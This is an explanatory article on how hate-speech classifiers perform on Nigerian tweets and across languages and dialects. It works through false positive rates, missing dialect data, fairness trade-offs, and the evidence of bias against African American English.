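The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, and Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results less certain. Each one accounts for a forty-ninth of the average precision, so moving a single hateful tweet from the bottom of the ranking to the top would add at least two percentage points. The published interval for the Nigerian-adapted model is 33.7 ± 4.5, which overlaps with BERTweet's, and the data can't show which model is better.

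Recall is more uncertain. If a classifier finds 29 of the 49 hateful tweets, its recall is 59%, but the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 45% to 72%. Prevalence is also uncertain, since 49 hateful tweets in 30,000 is consistent with a rate from about 0.12% to 0.22%.

The false positive rate doesn't have this problem, because the sample has almost 30,000 non-hateful tweets. If a classifier flags 0.9% of them, the true rate on similar tweets is very likely between 0.8% and 1.0%. A random sample of this size therefore measures over-flagging much better than missed hate, though the study reports neither rate directly.

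### A Hausa greeting scored as a slur

The team trained one copy of XLM-T on HateXplain, an American dataset, and another on NaijaHate, a Nigerian one. The American-trained copy had an average precision of 84.2% on American posts but 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. On the same tweets, the Nigerian-trained copy had 22.5%.

The American-trained classifier gave very high hate scores to tweets containing the Hausa greeting *ya kike* ("how are you?"), whose second word is spelled like an American slur for Jews. The copy trained on NaijaHate did not. Hausa speakers say *ya kike* to a woman and *ya kake* to a man, so the error would affect people greeting women.

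Both copies started from the same pretrained model, so the difference must have come from the labelled examples. The classifier had presumably learned from HateXplain, which contained no Hausa, that the word almost always signals hate. Tonneau and colleagues found the error by reading misclassified tweets. They don't report how many greetings the classifier got wrong, so the example shows that this kind of false positive happens but not how often.

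Training on Nigerian data did not help much when the data covered too few topics. HERDPhobia contains only hate against Fulani herdsmen, and a classifier trained on it was poor at finding other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. HSCodeMix comes from the EndSARS protests against police violence and the 2023 presidential election. On random tweets, the classifier trained on HERDPhobia scored 3.3% and the one trained on HSCodeMix scored 1.9%, no better than Perspective or GPT-3.5, which the team had not trained on Nigerian data.

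### Pretraining on Nigerian tweets

Pretraining on Nigerian tweets also improved performance. NaijaXLM-T and XLM-T both start from the multilingual encoder XLM-R, but NaijaXLM-T has further pretraining on the 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, and XLM-T on 198 million tweets in many languages. To compare them fairly, the team also pretrained a version of NaijaXLM-T on only 198 million Nigerian tweets. It scored 33.1% on the random sample, against 22.5% for XLM-T. Using all 2.2 billion tweets added almost nothing, which is encouraging for countries where fewer tweets are available.

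Pretraining text has to match the tweets' register as well as their country. A version of XLM-R also pretrained on Nigerian Pidgin news scored 19.1%, slightly below ordinary XLM-R at 22.1%, probably because news is written so differently from tweets. Two models pretrained on abusive posts, mostly American, scored only 7.6% and 10.1%.

BERTweet, which was pretrained only on English tweets, did as well as NaijaXLM-T, which makes sense given that 77% of Nigerian tweets are in English. The random-sample scores therefore mostly measure how well a classifier finds hate in English. Annotators judged the languages of 500 random tweets and found about 7% in Pidgin and 1.2% in Hausa. At those rates, the random sample used for scoring would contain about 2,200 Pidgin tweets and 360 Hausa ones. If hate is equally common in each language, only three or four of the 49 hateful tweets would be in Pidgin,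 and probably none in Hausa.

This limits what the study can show about a dispute over how to sample tweets for labelling. When the team trained classifiers on equal numbers of tweets with the same share of hate, those trained on tweets selected through active learning performed consistently better on random tweets than those trained on tweets selected by keyword. The gain was largest for models that had not been pretrained on African languages, such as BERTweet. Muhammad and colleagues, however, consider active learning "not ideal" for labelling hate in under-resourced African languages. When they reused NaijaHate's Pidgin tweets for AfriHate, they relabelled the ones marked hateful or offensive.

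The two positions are compatible. Model-guided sampling found more varied hate than the keyword list did, which is good evidence for using it on a mostly English stream. The worry about smaller languages is that the model selects which tweets people label, and one that performs poorly on Hausa may select unsuitable tweets. The test had no more than a handful of hateful tweets outside English, too few to show whether this happens.

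### Reviewing 9,200 tweets a day

Given these scores, Tonneau and colleagues advise against removing tweets automatically and ask instead how many tweets people would have to review. The share of tweets sent for review is

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision.

People in Nigeria posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. At a prevalence of 0.16%, about 1,470 of them were hateful. Reviewers who read the 1% of tweets that the classifier scores highest, or 9,200 a day, would find 60% of the hateful ones, or about 880. They would need to read 60% of all tweets, chosen at random, to find as many.

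| Share reviewed | Tweets a day | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9,200 | 880 | 8,320 | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| Top 10% | 92,000 | 1,120 | 90,880 | 1.2% | 9.9% |

In the first row, about nine flags in ten are wrong, although the classifier flags fewer than 1% of harmless tweets at the same threshold. A company could truthfully publish only the second figure and leave readers thinking that few flags are wrong.

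Increasing the share of tweets reviewed from 1% to 10% raises recall only from 60% to 76%. Reviewers would read another 82,800 tweets to find about 240 more hateful ones, or roughly 350 tweets for each.

Reviewing the top 1% is feasible for a small team. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, assume that a reviewer can read 100 tweets an hour, so 9,200 tweets would take about 12 eight-hour shifts. With three people reading each tweet, the study's deliberately cautious baseline, the work would take about 35 shifts. Reviewing the top 10% would take 115 shifts with one reader per tweet and 345 with three.

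The arithmetic holds only if reviewers always decide correctly. If they wrongly upheld 5% of the harmless flags (an invented figure), they would remove about 416 harmless tweets a day alongside the 880 hateful ones. Even a small error rate matters because the queue contains so many harmless tweets. Reviewers who don't know a tweet's dialect will presumably make more mistakes.

The harmless total includes offensive tweets, which made up 1.6% of the random sample, ten times the share of hateful ones. That is about 14,700 offensive tweets a day, more than the whole review queue, so many of the wrong flags are probably insults that don't attack anyone for a protected characteristic. Some might break other rules. In the top-scored sample, though, 28% of tweets were neither hateful nor offensive.

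The same classifier can be more precise when a decision depends on more than one tweet. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), a field experiment in Nigeria, used it to find users who spread ethnic hate. Users qualified if they had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that scored above 0.9 for hate and above 0.5 for having an ethnic target. When the team read the posts of 50 such users, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. That is much better than one correct flag in ten, but the method misses anyone who engaged with hate only once.

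### HateDay: the same test in eight languages and four countries

Nigeria was not unusual. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled at random from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. It took 20,000 original tweets for each of eight languages, and another 20,000 for each of four countries whose Twitter users write mostly in English (the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria). Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, a higher share than in NaijaHate, partly because *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups as hate.

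The team tested each classifier on existing academic datasets, on functional tests (short written cases that each check one ability) and on the random tweets. Average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

The five European languages averaged 23.1% on random tweets, compared with 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored 10.1%, about the same as Arabic, and French scored 37.7%. The amount of data doesn't explain the ranking, since the academic datasets had about 590,000 labelled examples in English and 18,000 in French. Performance tended to be better where existing datasets covered the groups attacked in the random tweets, and the correlation between this match and average precision was 0.76. That figure comes from only 12 languages and countries, but it fits the failure of HERDPhobia in Nigeria. Political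 hate was common in English tweets, and the datasets largely ignored it.

A low average precision for a language doesn't show that its speakers lose more harmless posts. The score depends on how rare hate is, how much of it the classifier misses, and how many harmless tweets the classifier ranks highly. India scored 42.9% and Kenya 9.1%, but 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful and only 0.2% of the Kenyan ones. Compared with random sorting, Kenya's score is better.

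In *HateDay*, an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Many of the neutral ones quoted hate to discuss it, such as a tweet asking whether the person who had called Ukrainians "subhumans" was a political scientist. Others were replies that might have been hateful but couldn't be judged without the tweet they answered.

### The 2026 measurement and GPT-5.1

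The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues extended this work to 540,000 tweets from the same day, including 30,000 random ones for each language and country. This time annotators applied Twitter's policy, which did not count attacks on political groups as hate.

In *HateDay*, the classifier trained on NaijaHate scored 30.9% on random Nigerian tweets, against 8.6% for Perspective, similar to the results in the original study. In the 2026 sample, 51 of the 30,000 Nigerian tweets were hateful, and Perspective scored highest, at 5%. The Nigerian-trained classifier was also tested, so it must have scored about 5% or less. The narrower definition may explain part of this drop, but Perspective's score fell much less under the same change. Chance may also have contributed, since each sample had only about 50 hateful tweets. Local training data gave a large advantage in two samples and none in a third,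 so the size of the benefit is much less certain than NaijaHate alone suggests.

The study also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model from late 2025 that had no training on the tweets. Its prompt defined hate speech and said that merely offensive or political posts did not count. In every language, it found most of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. GPT-3.5 had the same basic problem in the NaijaHate study, though GPT-5.1 was a far better model. The prompt also asked only for a yes or no, so a platform would have no score for ranking tweets and no threshold to raise. Stronger models have come out since and might do better, especially if asked for a score.

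Classifiers that give scores were more useful for deciding what people should read. Averaged across the eight languages, half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The team also found that two thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or reposts in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% got 80% of all the engagement. They therefore simulated a queue that ranked each tweet by

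priority = hate score × log(1 + engagement),

where engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would cost an estimated 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, about half the cost of reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets themselves.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists online because of how companies spend money, not because of limits in detection technology. The evidence supports this better for German than for Arabic, which needed at least ten times as many reviewers for a similar result. The simulation does not cover Nigeria, and it measures how much hate reviewers stop but not how many harmless tweets they remove by mistake. In practice, only 4 of the 51 hateful Nigerian tweets were gone five months later, and the users who posted them may have deleted some of those themselves.

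### Whose harmless tweets?

NaijaHate doesn't report false positive rates by dialect, language or ethnic group, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether the 8,320 harmless tweets flagged each day are spread evenly across Nigeria or concentrated among a few groups.

The overall figures could hide a high false positive rate on Hausa tweets, which make up 1.2% of the stream, or about 11,000 tweets a day. If the classifier flagged 10% of the harmless ones (a hypothetical rate), Hausa speakers would receive about 1,100 of the 8,320 wrong flags. The overall false positive rate would still be 0.9%, and average precision would barely reflect the problem if most hateful tweets were in English.

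The random sample is probably large enough to detect a gap like that. Among 360 Hausa tweets, a classifier with a 10% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 36, while one with the overall rate would wrongly flag about three. Among the roughly 2,200 Pidgin tweets, a classifier with the overall rate would wrongly flag about 20, enough to notice if the true rate were two or three times higher. Someone would need to label the language of each tweet in the sample and count the wrong flags for each language, which is far less work than labelling the tweets for hate was.

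Ethnic group would be harder to measure, because Igbo and Yoruba users may both tweet in English and the team removed usernames from the data it released. The team originally collected tweets using the locations in users' profiles, so it could perhaps compare Kano with Lagos itself. That would show whether people in one city lose more harmless tweets than people in the other, but it would count a Hausa trader in Lagos who calls his customers *aboki* with the south.

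## How missing dialect data produces unequal false positives

The Nigerian studies measured how often classifiers are wrong, but not whose harmless posts they flag. There is good reason to expect that missing dialect data makes false positives fall unevenly across dialects. The argument has four steps, some much better supported than others.

1. Few posts in a dialect reach the training data, and those that do are unusually likely to be hateful or abusive. Researchers have measured this in some datasets, such as AfriHate's Twi tweets, but for most dialects it is an assumption.
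2. The classifier then treats some of the dialect's ordinary words as signs of hate. For a classifier that counts words, this is provable arithmetic. For neural networks, experiments have shown it with the names of groups.
3. Harmless posts in the dialect therefore score higher, on average, than other harmless posts. There is good evidence of such a gap for African American English, but for low-resource dialects it is mostly an assumption.
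4. A single threshold flags more of the harmless posts in that dialect. This follows mathematically from the higher scores.

Missing data can instead lower a dialect's scores, so that hateful posts in it stay online. A dialect can also have more false positives because hate is more common in it, whether or not data is missing.

### A word that appears only as an insult

Suppose a word is an insult in dialect A but a friendly form of address in dialect B, much as *aboki* is heard differently across Nigeria. A team collects 1,000 hateful and 4,000 harmless posts, all in dialect A. The word appears in 40 of the hateful posts and 10 of the harmless ones.

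A naive Bayes classifier, which relies on word counts, gives each word the weight

weight = ln(share of hateful posts with the word / share of harmless posts with the word)

and adds up the weights of the words in a post. Here the shares are 4% and 0.25%, so the weight is ln 16, or 2.77. The table shows what happens when the team adds ordinary posts in dialect B, a tenth of which contain the word. The last column is the score of a harmless post whose other words, together with the classifier's constant, add up to −1.5. All the numbers are invented.

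| Dialect B posts added | Harmless posts with the word | Weight of the word | Score of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 4,000 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 50 of 4,400 | 1.26 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 110 of 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the classifier flags the post only when dialect B is absent from the training data. Every label in the example is correct, so rechecking the labels would not reveal the problem.

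The extra posts have to be ordinary ones, because a keyword search for insults may still leave out the friendly use of the word.

A neural network also uses the surrounding words, so it can learn that a word is hostile in one context and friendly in another, but it needs examples of both. The American-trained classifier that scored a Hausa greeting as a slur had no labelled Hausa posts to learn from.

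Something similar may happen between languages. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) discusses models trained on one language and tested on another. For hate against women, macro F1 fell by more than 25% in four of six pairings. One hypothesis is that the models mistake offensive interjections in the unfamiliar language for hatred of women, but the drop could also come from missed hate.

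A classifier's performance on a language depends on more than the number of posts from that language. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model, on hate-speech data in 14 languages. The table compares F1 scores for models trained on one language alone, on all the data pooled, and on a pool with 2,000 posts from each language.

| Language | Own data only | All data pooled | Equal pool |
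|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 |

Equal shares of the pool recovered only one to three points, which suggests that a small share was not the main problem. Bengali also had about 9,000 training posts, as many as English, so it was not short of data. The content of the posts probably matters as well as their number. Bokaei and colleagues report only F1, which doesn't show whether the pooled models flagged more harmless Bengali posts or missed more hateful ones.

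### Group names as signs of hate

The best evidence that missing harmless examples cause false positives comes from how classifiers treat the names of groups. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect toxic comments, meaning ones rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. This category is broader than hate speech. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a very high toxicity score.

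"Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" would have been toxic. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice, while "heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments than overall.

As with the invented word, correct labels can still lead to false positives. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page, describes a toxicity model whose builders had audited their labels before users noticed the false positives. A second audit found that most comments naming a race, religion or gender were correctly labelled toxic, but the model had learned to associate the names themselves with toxicity.

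Dixon and colleagues then tested the cause by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to supply harmless uses of the over-represented names. As a control, they made a second version of the data with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained the model ten times on each version and tested it on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all …" and "I am a … person, ask me anything", with different group names in the gap.

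The gap was measured as the sum of the differences between each name's false positive rate and the overall rate. This sum was 29% lower with the chosen passages and 5% higher with the random ones, while performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The two versions differed only in which harmless text they included, so the lack of harmless examples must have caused part of the gap. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because encyclopedia articles are a poor substitute for the way people talk about themselves in comments.

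Google's Perspective API later used the same method. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares its first toxicity model with a later one. In the first, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored below a toxic sentence about another group only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the later model, this rose to 91%. The improvement was less consistent on short real comments. The groups whose scores did not improve, such as Black and Asian people, were those for which the builders had added no harmless examples. This also suggests that missing examples were the cause of the false positives.

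Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the problem comes from the names themselves. They trained a hate-speech classifier on posts from Gab, a lightly moderated American social network. Then they trained another with an extra penalty,

α × the sum of φ(*w*)² over the group names *w* in the post,

where φ(*w*) is the change in the model's prediction when the name is deleted, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure of the gap in false positives between posts that name a group and posts in general fell from 35.6 to 18.7, while F1 stayed at about 0.38. So reliance on the names seems to explain about half of the gap. Both classifiers were poor at finding hate, though, and a stronger one might behave differently.

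These errors depend on a post's topic, not its dialect, since anyone who mentions Muslims can trigger them. But people often mention their own group in everyday posts, so a classifier trained on L-HSAB, for instance, might penalise a Syrian woman's post about Syrian cooking for both the word "Syrian" and her dialect. To separate the two effects, an audit would have to compare her posts that name the group with those that don't.

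### One threshold for two dialects

Suppose a classifier's raw scores for harmless posts follow bell curves centred on 0 in dialect A and on 0.5 in dialect B, both with a standard deviation of 1. The platform flags every post that scores above 2. That threshold is 2 standard deviations above the average for A but only 1.5 above it for B, so the platform flags 2.3% of harmless posts in A and 6.7% in B.

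The table shows the same model at other thresholds. The last column assumes that 5% of harmless posts are in dialect B.

| Threshold | Harmless A posts flagged | Harmless B posts flagged | Ratio | B's share of all wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 20% |

Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags in both dialects, but a larger share of the remaining ones fall on speakers of B. A company that raises its threshold, as Meta said it would in January 2025, could truthfully report fewer mistakes in every dialect despite this growing inequality.

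The problem barely shows in the overall false positive rate. At a threshold of 2, that rate is 2.5%, compared with 2.3% if B's posts scored the same as A's, a difference most researchers would ignore.

Some ways of testing each group separately also hide unequal false positives. AUC, a common measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave much higher scores to any comment containing the word "short". They measured AUC separately for comments containing "short", "average" and "tall", and it was 0.93 for each set because the classifier still usually ranked toxic comments above harmless ones within that set. When they pooled the three sets, AUC fell to 0.79.

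Real shifts in scores can be large. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open toxicity classifier on written test cases in eleven languages. Its typical score for harmless cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless French cases and 58% of the Portuguese ones. These rates are much higher than one would expect for ordinary posts because the cases deliberately resemble hate, for example by quoting it to object. The results also compare languages, not dialects, and the cases differ somewhat between languages, so they don't establish the size of any shift between dialects.

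### When hate is more common in one dialect

Unequal false positives can also arise when a classifier is equally good at reading both dialects. Suppose that 0.2% of posts in one dialect are hateful and 1% in another, and that the classifier has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.6 in both. Out of 100,000 posts in the first dialect, 200 are hateful and the classifier catches 120. Half of its flags are wrong, so it also flags 120 of the 99,800 harmless posts, or 0.12%. In the second dialect, it catches 600 of the 1,000 hateful posts and flags 600 of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 0.61%. In general,

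false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall,

where *p* is the prevalence. A harmless speaker of the second dialect is five times as likely to lose a post, although precision and recall are the same.

Prevalence can differ this much between languages. In the 2026 audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.11% of Portuguese tweets were hateful, compared with 0.60% of French ones. With the same precision and recall as above, the false positive rates would be 0.07% and 0.36%. The audit did not measure prevalence by dialect.

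*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain a dispute about software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company that made the software replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when prevalence differs, equal precision forces false positive rates or recall to differ.

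Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores rather than flags. In terms of hate speech, they considered three conditions:

- Among posts with a score of 0.7, 70% are hateful in each dialect (calibration).
- Harmless posts have the same average score in each dialect.
- Hateful posts have the same average score in each dialect.

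All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or hate is equally common in both dialects. They can all come close to holding only if one of those situations nearly applies. This applies to any scoring method, including human judgement.

A platform therefore has to choose what to equalise. If it sets a false positive rate of 0.12% in both of the dialects above and recall stays at 60%, precision will be 50% in the first dialect and 83% in the second. If it also requires 50% precision in both, recall in the second dialect falls to 12%, and most of the hate there stays up. For someone worried about losing harmless posts, the false positive rate is the right measure, because it is the chance that a harmless post is flagged. Calibration matters more to a reviewer who has to decide how much to trust a score.

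These results don't justify every gap in false positive rates. If a classifier has equal precision and recall on two dialects but three times the false positive rate on one, hate must be roughly three times as common in that dialect. If hate is equally common in both, the gap must have another cause, such as missing data. However, higher scores for a dialect's harmless posts don't prove that data is missing. If hate is more common in a dialect, a well-calibrated classifier that detects the dialect will give all posts in it somewhat higher scores.

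Wrong labels can invalidate all of these tests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 posts in a dialect are hateful, that annotators from elsewhere mislabel 30 friendly posts as hateful, and that the classifier flags only those 40. Its measured precision is 100% and its measured false positive rate is zero, but three quarters of its flags are wrong and it flags about 3% of harmless posts. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels.

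### When missing data hides hate

Missing data can also lower a dialect's scores. If none of a post's words appeared in a naive Bayes classifier's training data, the post's score is the share of hateful posts in that data. If that share is 10%, the post scores 0.10 and stays up, however vicious it is. Mostly hostile training data has the opposite effect. About 95% of AfriHate's Twi tweets are hateful or abusive, so a naive Bayes classifier trained on them would flag any post made up entirely of words missing from that data.

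An experiment by Haj Ahmed and colleagues comes close to this extreme. They represented the tweets in L-HSAB with word vectors from several sources and trained simple classifiers on them. F1 was about 0.69 with Arabic vectors, but 0.06 and 0 with two sets of vectors built mostly from English text. The classifier with an F1 of 0 found no hateful tweets. Presumably the English vectors had no entries for Arabic words, so every tweet looked alike and the classifier gave them all the most common label, which in L-HSAB is normal.

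Dialects usually fall between these extremes, because they share many words with the variety in the training data. A classifier trained on Lebanese tweets may therefore make both errors on Syrian tweets, giving too much weight to *za'ran* and too little to *shabbiha*.

Extending the two-dialect model shows how the errors can combine. Suppose hateful posts in dialect A have scores centred on 3 and the threshold is still 2. The table gives three ways in which dialect B might differ. The AUC columns use Borkan and colleagues' measures. One uses only dialect B, one compares B's harmless posts with A's hateful posts, and one compares B's hateful posts with A's harmless posts.

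| Dialect | Centre of scores, harmless / hateful | Harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC within the dialect | AUC, its harmless vs A's hateful | AUC, its hateful vs A's harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 3 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B, scores too high | 0.5 / 3.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| B, scores too low | −0.5 / 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
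| B, poorly separated | 0.5 / 2.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A separate threshold for dialect B would correct scores that are uniformly too high or too low. It would not help if the scores separate hateful from harmless posts poorly, because raising the threshold to spare harmless posts would also let more hate through. We would expect poor separation if the classifier has learned the dialect less well.

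Sabadin and colleagues found signs of all three patterns. Their simplest system flagged any post that contained a word from a multilingual list of offensive words. It flagged 53% of the harmless English cases but only 4% of the Arabic ones, and it missed every Arabic example of implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults. The kind of error speakers faced depended largely on how well the list covered their language. Across the eleven languages, the more harmless cases the system flagged, the less hate it missed (a correlation of −0.91).

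The toxicity classifier's training data included no Portuguese, Polish or Dutch, but this lack of labelled examples did not affect all three languages in the same way. The classifier flagged 58% of harmless cases in Portuguese, near the top of the range, but 41% in Polish and 39% in Dutch, near the bottom. It missed 46% of implicit hate in Polish, compared with 25% in Portuguese.

One newer guard model flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic cases, more than in any other language. It also missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, but less than 6% in every other language except romanised Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that over-flagging and missed hate both happen because classifiers judge a message by its words rather than by what it does. They work for or advise a company that sells behaviour-based detection, so they have an interest in this explanation, but the measurements come from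 public models and test cases.

Together, the arithmetic and the experiments suggest when each error is more likely. The table lists tendencies, except in the threshold row, where the effect is certain.

| | Wrong flags more likely | Missed hate more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The dialect's everyday words | Resemble insults in the training data | Do not resemble them |
| The dialect's own insults | Also appear in the training data | Have different words, spellings or script |
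| The dialect's posts in the training data | Came from searches for insults | Were lost to language filters |
| Most training posts | Hateful or abusive | Harmless |
| Threshold | Low | High |

### What data would tell the causes apart

An audit would need a random sample of posts from each dialect, labeled by people who speak it, with the classifier's score and decision for each post. Auditors could then check whether harmless posts score too high and hateful posts too low. They could use the share of hateful posts in each sample to work out how much of any gap in false positives the formula could explain.

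False positives are much easier to measure than missed hate, as in the Nigerian random sample. A team would need about 340 harmless posts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 2.3% and 6.7%. The roughly 360 Hausa tweets in the Nigerian sample would be just enough. The team would need about 2,400 posts in each dialect to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 0.12% and 0.61%.

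Measuring missed hate takes less effort with written test cases than with random posts, but the test cases cover only what their writers thought to include, which may differ from what people post.

Comparing many dialects at once can also mislead, because one will come last even if the classifier's true error rate is the same for all of them. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages or dialects with an identical true error rate of 10%. The best and worst differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases in each, and by 4.6 points with 400. A gap of this size among ten dialects may be due entirely to chance.

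None of these comparisons proves that missing data caused a gap. To test this, a team could repeat Dixon and colleagues' experiment with dialects, retraining the classifier several times with a few hundred extra ordinary posts in dialect B and several times with the same number in dialect A. If B's harmless posts score lower only after the B posts are added, the lack of such posts was at least part of the cause. The team would also have to check whether the scores of B's hateful posts dropped, because a classifier that gives lower scores to everything in the dialect would pass the same test.

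## The evidence from African American English

Researchers have measured over-flagging more thoroughly in African American English than in any other dialect. Dees (2025), in *Language, Identity, and Bias*, cites an estimate that over 30 million people in the United States speak it. It has its own grammar and vocabulary. For example, "I be eating" means "I usually eat" and "finna" means "about to". English has more text and more hate-speech labels than any other language. Sabadin and colleagues point out that if classifiers still misclassify text in one of its dialects, a shortage of data can't be the only problem.

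*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Google's Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In African American English the two sentences mean the same thing, and its speakers don't find the second one offensive.

### Guessing a tweet's dialect

Twitter doesn't record its users' race or dialect, so both main studies, from 2019, relied on a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. To build it, they collected about 59 million American tweets with locations attached and looked up the racial make-up of each tweet's neighbourhood in the census. From this the model learned which words are typical of African American, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. Given a new tweet, it estimates how much of the wording comes from each of the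 four vocabularies.

Sap and colleagues' study counted a tweet as African American English if the model estimated that share at above 80%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) instead averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets and kept only users above 80% for one group. That left 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones. The study uses the word "aligned" because many Black Americans don't use the dialect, or use it only sometimes, and some of its users aren't Black.

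### Labels and false positives

Sap and colleagues began with the labels in two popular datasets annotated by crowdworkers. The 2017 dataset is the set of about 25,000 tweets described earlier, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The 2018 dataset has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

In the 2017 dataset, the estimated share of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label and −0.41 with "neither". Its correlation with "hate speech" was close to zero (−0.06). In the 2018 dataset, the correlations were 0.35 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". To check that no single word was responsible, the team removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlations. The only large change came from removing tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final *-a*, which many Black speakers use among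 themselves in a friendly way. This lowered the correlation with "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05.

The team then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets held out from training. The table shows each classifier's accuracy and its false-positive rate for each label, which is the share of tweets without that label that the classifier wrongly gave it.

| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called hateful | Wrongly called harmless |
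|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 2017 dataset | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| 2018 dataset | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 2018 dataset | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 30.5% |

Overall accuracy does not reveal this disparity. On the 2017 dataset, accuracy was higher for African American English than for white-aligned tweets, even though tweets in African American English were wrongly labelled "offensive" five times as often. The last column shows the opposite error. The classifier trained on the 2018 dataset failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

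The 46.3% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators labelled 97% of the African American English tweets in that test set as offensive or hateful, leaving only 49 harmless ones. The rate also seems to be calculated over more than those 49 tweets, because tweets labelled as hate speech count as "not offensive" too. When Xia and colleagues repeated the test, they got 38.27%, which is not a possible share of 49 tweets. Their figures and the original 46.3% all fit a group of 162 tweets, about 113 of which would be hate speech.

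If so, the classifier wrongly called about 75 of the 162 tweets offensive, and annotators had labelled at least 26 of those 75 as hate speech. The 46.3% then includes errors on hate speech, and the false positive rate for harmless tweets can't be calculated from the published numbers. The 2018 dataset is a better guide, since about 29% of its African American English test tweets were not labelled as toxic. The rates there were 26.0% against 4.5%.

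### "Up to two times"

The study's best-known result comes from a different test, in which Sap and colleagues ran the two classifiers on 56 million tweets from the collection behind the dialect model. These tweets have no labels for hate or abuse. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset, the average probabilities of being abusive were 24.6% and 11.4%. Both classifiers' averages were slightly more than twice as high for tweets in African American English.

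A further test used 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by Black participants had an average probability of 20.0% of being classified as offensive, about 1.5 times the 13.5% for white participants.

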